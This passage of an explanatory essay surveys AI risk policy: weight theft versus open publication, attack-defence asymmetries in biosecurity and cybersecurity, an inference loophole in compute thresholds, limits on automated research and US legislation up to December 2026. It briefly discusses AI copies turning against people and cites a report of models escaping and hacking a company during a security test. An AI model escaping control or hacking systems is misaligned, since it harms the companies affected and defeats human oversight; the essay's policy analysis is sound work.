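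Publishing a model's weights lets anyone copy the model, but competitors also need chips. According to Transformer, DeepSeek's chief executive told investors that he needed 200,000 of Huawei's chips to train a leading model but could get only 16,000.

Efforts to prevent theft of model weights can conflict with efforts to prevent concentration of power. Restricting access to the weights leaves control with the few people who have it, but publishing them means that any dangerous abilities can't be recalled. The disagreement is partly political. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #78*, describe two open letters from that summer, one on the importance of open-weight models and the other calling for control over the pace of AI development.

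*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping the best models available to many users. Companies can make a model widely available without publishing its weights by running it themselves and selling access, though they can also withdraw that access.

### Viruses spread themselves, but vaccines don't

AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines. Chan and colleagues point out that a virus then copies itself and spreads from person to person, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each patient. Designing the vaccine faster doesn't shorten those steps.

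Institutions also add delays. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that a key US meeting on whether to authorise Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the regulator has to give at least 15 days' notice of such meetings. The paper compares fitting a century of technological change into a decade to having that change happen at the normal pace while everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

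*My response to AI 2027* (2025) is more optimistic about defence. It estimates that cleaner indoor air could cut the transmission of airborne diseases fourfold, that telling people immediately when they are infected could cut it threefold, and that strengthening the immune system of the airways could cut it by a factor of 1.5. Together, these would cut transmission by a factor of 18. Someone with measles typically infects about 15 people if nobody is immune, so a cut this large would bring the number below one and the disease would die out. The factors are rough guesses, and they may overlap. But the measures would work against an unknown virus, so people could take them before an attack instead of waiting for a vaccine. People would still have to install the equipment in millions of buildings, which AI can't do on its own.

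Computer security is different because attack and defence are both mostly software. Defenders can run copies too, and they may get the best ones first. Conger reports in *Autonomous Threat* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each gave a specialised security model to a small group of organisations before any wider release. AI companies have still warned that such models could find flaws faster than defenders can fix them. If copies find 100 flaws a week and a hospital's staff can safely install only 20 fixes, the number of unfixed flaws grows by 80 a week, however quickly AI writes the fixes.

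Attackers also face physical delays, because someone with the design for a new weapon still needs materials, equipment and time to make it work. These delays give some protection against such weapons, but very little against a cyberattack or a coup. Chan and colleagues add that AI may become superhuman in a few fields, such as mathematics and computer security, long before it does so in general, which would give society more time to respond.

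### Which policies follow from which danger?

Nobody can undo the theft of a model's weights, so security has to be in place before the model is worth stealing. The highest level of security could take years to reach because it depends partly on special buildings and hardware. Publishing weights can't be undone either, so a developer that might do so has to look for dangerous abilities first.

Oversight of compute is mainly a response to the number of copies and to the concentration of power, because large populations need a lot of chips. Present rules mostly count the compute used in training. The European Union's AI Act, for example, has a threshold of $10^{25}$ operations. Ord explains how heavy use of inference could get around this. He suggests a rule of thumb in which each tenfold increase in inference is worth about 0.7 of a tenfold increase in training. If a model takes $10^{24}$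 operations to train and then uses 10,000 times the usual inference, its equivalent training compute is

$$10^{24 + 0.7 \times 4} = 10^{26.8}.$$

The model would officially stay below the threshold but perform like one well above it. Chan and colleagues suggest monitoring the data centres that do automated AI research and preparing ways to pause particular jobs there. This would cover how the chips are used both during and after training.

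Limiting the pace of automated research addresses both the uneven speed of attack and defence and the loss of human oversight. Governments could cap how much AI capabilities may increase in a given period, or require good monitoring before research continues. Chan and colleagues recommend considering both measures but see drawbacks. Slower progress would delay medical cures and other benefits, companies and countries would need a way to check that competitors were complying, and a government could abuse its power by slowing everyone except a favoured company.

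Because copies of a model share its flaws, outsiders should test it before a company uses it in its own research. By the time of a public release, millions of copies may already have been working inside the company. Governments can also fund medical defences that take years to prepare. Alignment research addresses whether the copies would turn against people in the first place, by trying to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023) lists it among Karnofsky's four priorities, along with monitoring for dangerous capabilities, careful AI companies and better information security.

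### What governments had done by December 2026

Compute policy was the most developed, at least between countries. The United States already restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push by both parties to tighten the restrictions in the year-end defence bill. In June, the government also restricted access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Models Escaped and Hacked a Company in Cybersecurity Test Gone Wrong*.

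Rules for automated research were much weaker. California and New York had passed laws on advanced AI, and the EU had a code of practice. Chan and colleagues say existing reporting rules, including these, either don't adequately cover AI research inside companies or don't specify what companies should measure.

The main federal proposal was the FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in July 2026. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) says that it would require risk-management plans, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that depend on the developer's size. The Act would also let the government suspend development or deployment of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This power comes closer to limiting the pace of research than audits or incident reports do, but it is meant for emergencies,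 and defences gradually falling behind might never trigger it.

The FRONTIER Act was still a bill at the end of November. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before new members take their seats in January has to start again. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November and promised more oversight of AI companies, but Lau and colleagues write that the form this will take isn't yet clear.

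Another dispute is whether states may set stricter rules. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a Utah bill that would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill died in the state senate after the White House opposed it. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would prevent states from imposing most such duties, though in a November summary one of its sponsors described it as letting more protective state laws stand.

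Meanwhile, Congress was making it easier to build the infrastructure that copies run on. On 1 December the House passed a bill to speed up permits for energy and other infrastructure. The Senate had already approved the bill, and President Trump supported it. CBS News' *House passes permitting reform bill that divided Democrats, sending it to Trump* reports that the bill would make data centres pay for the new power supplies they need, while opponents said it would make the centres easier to build.
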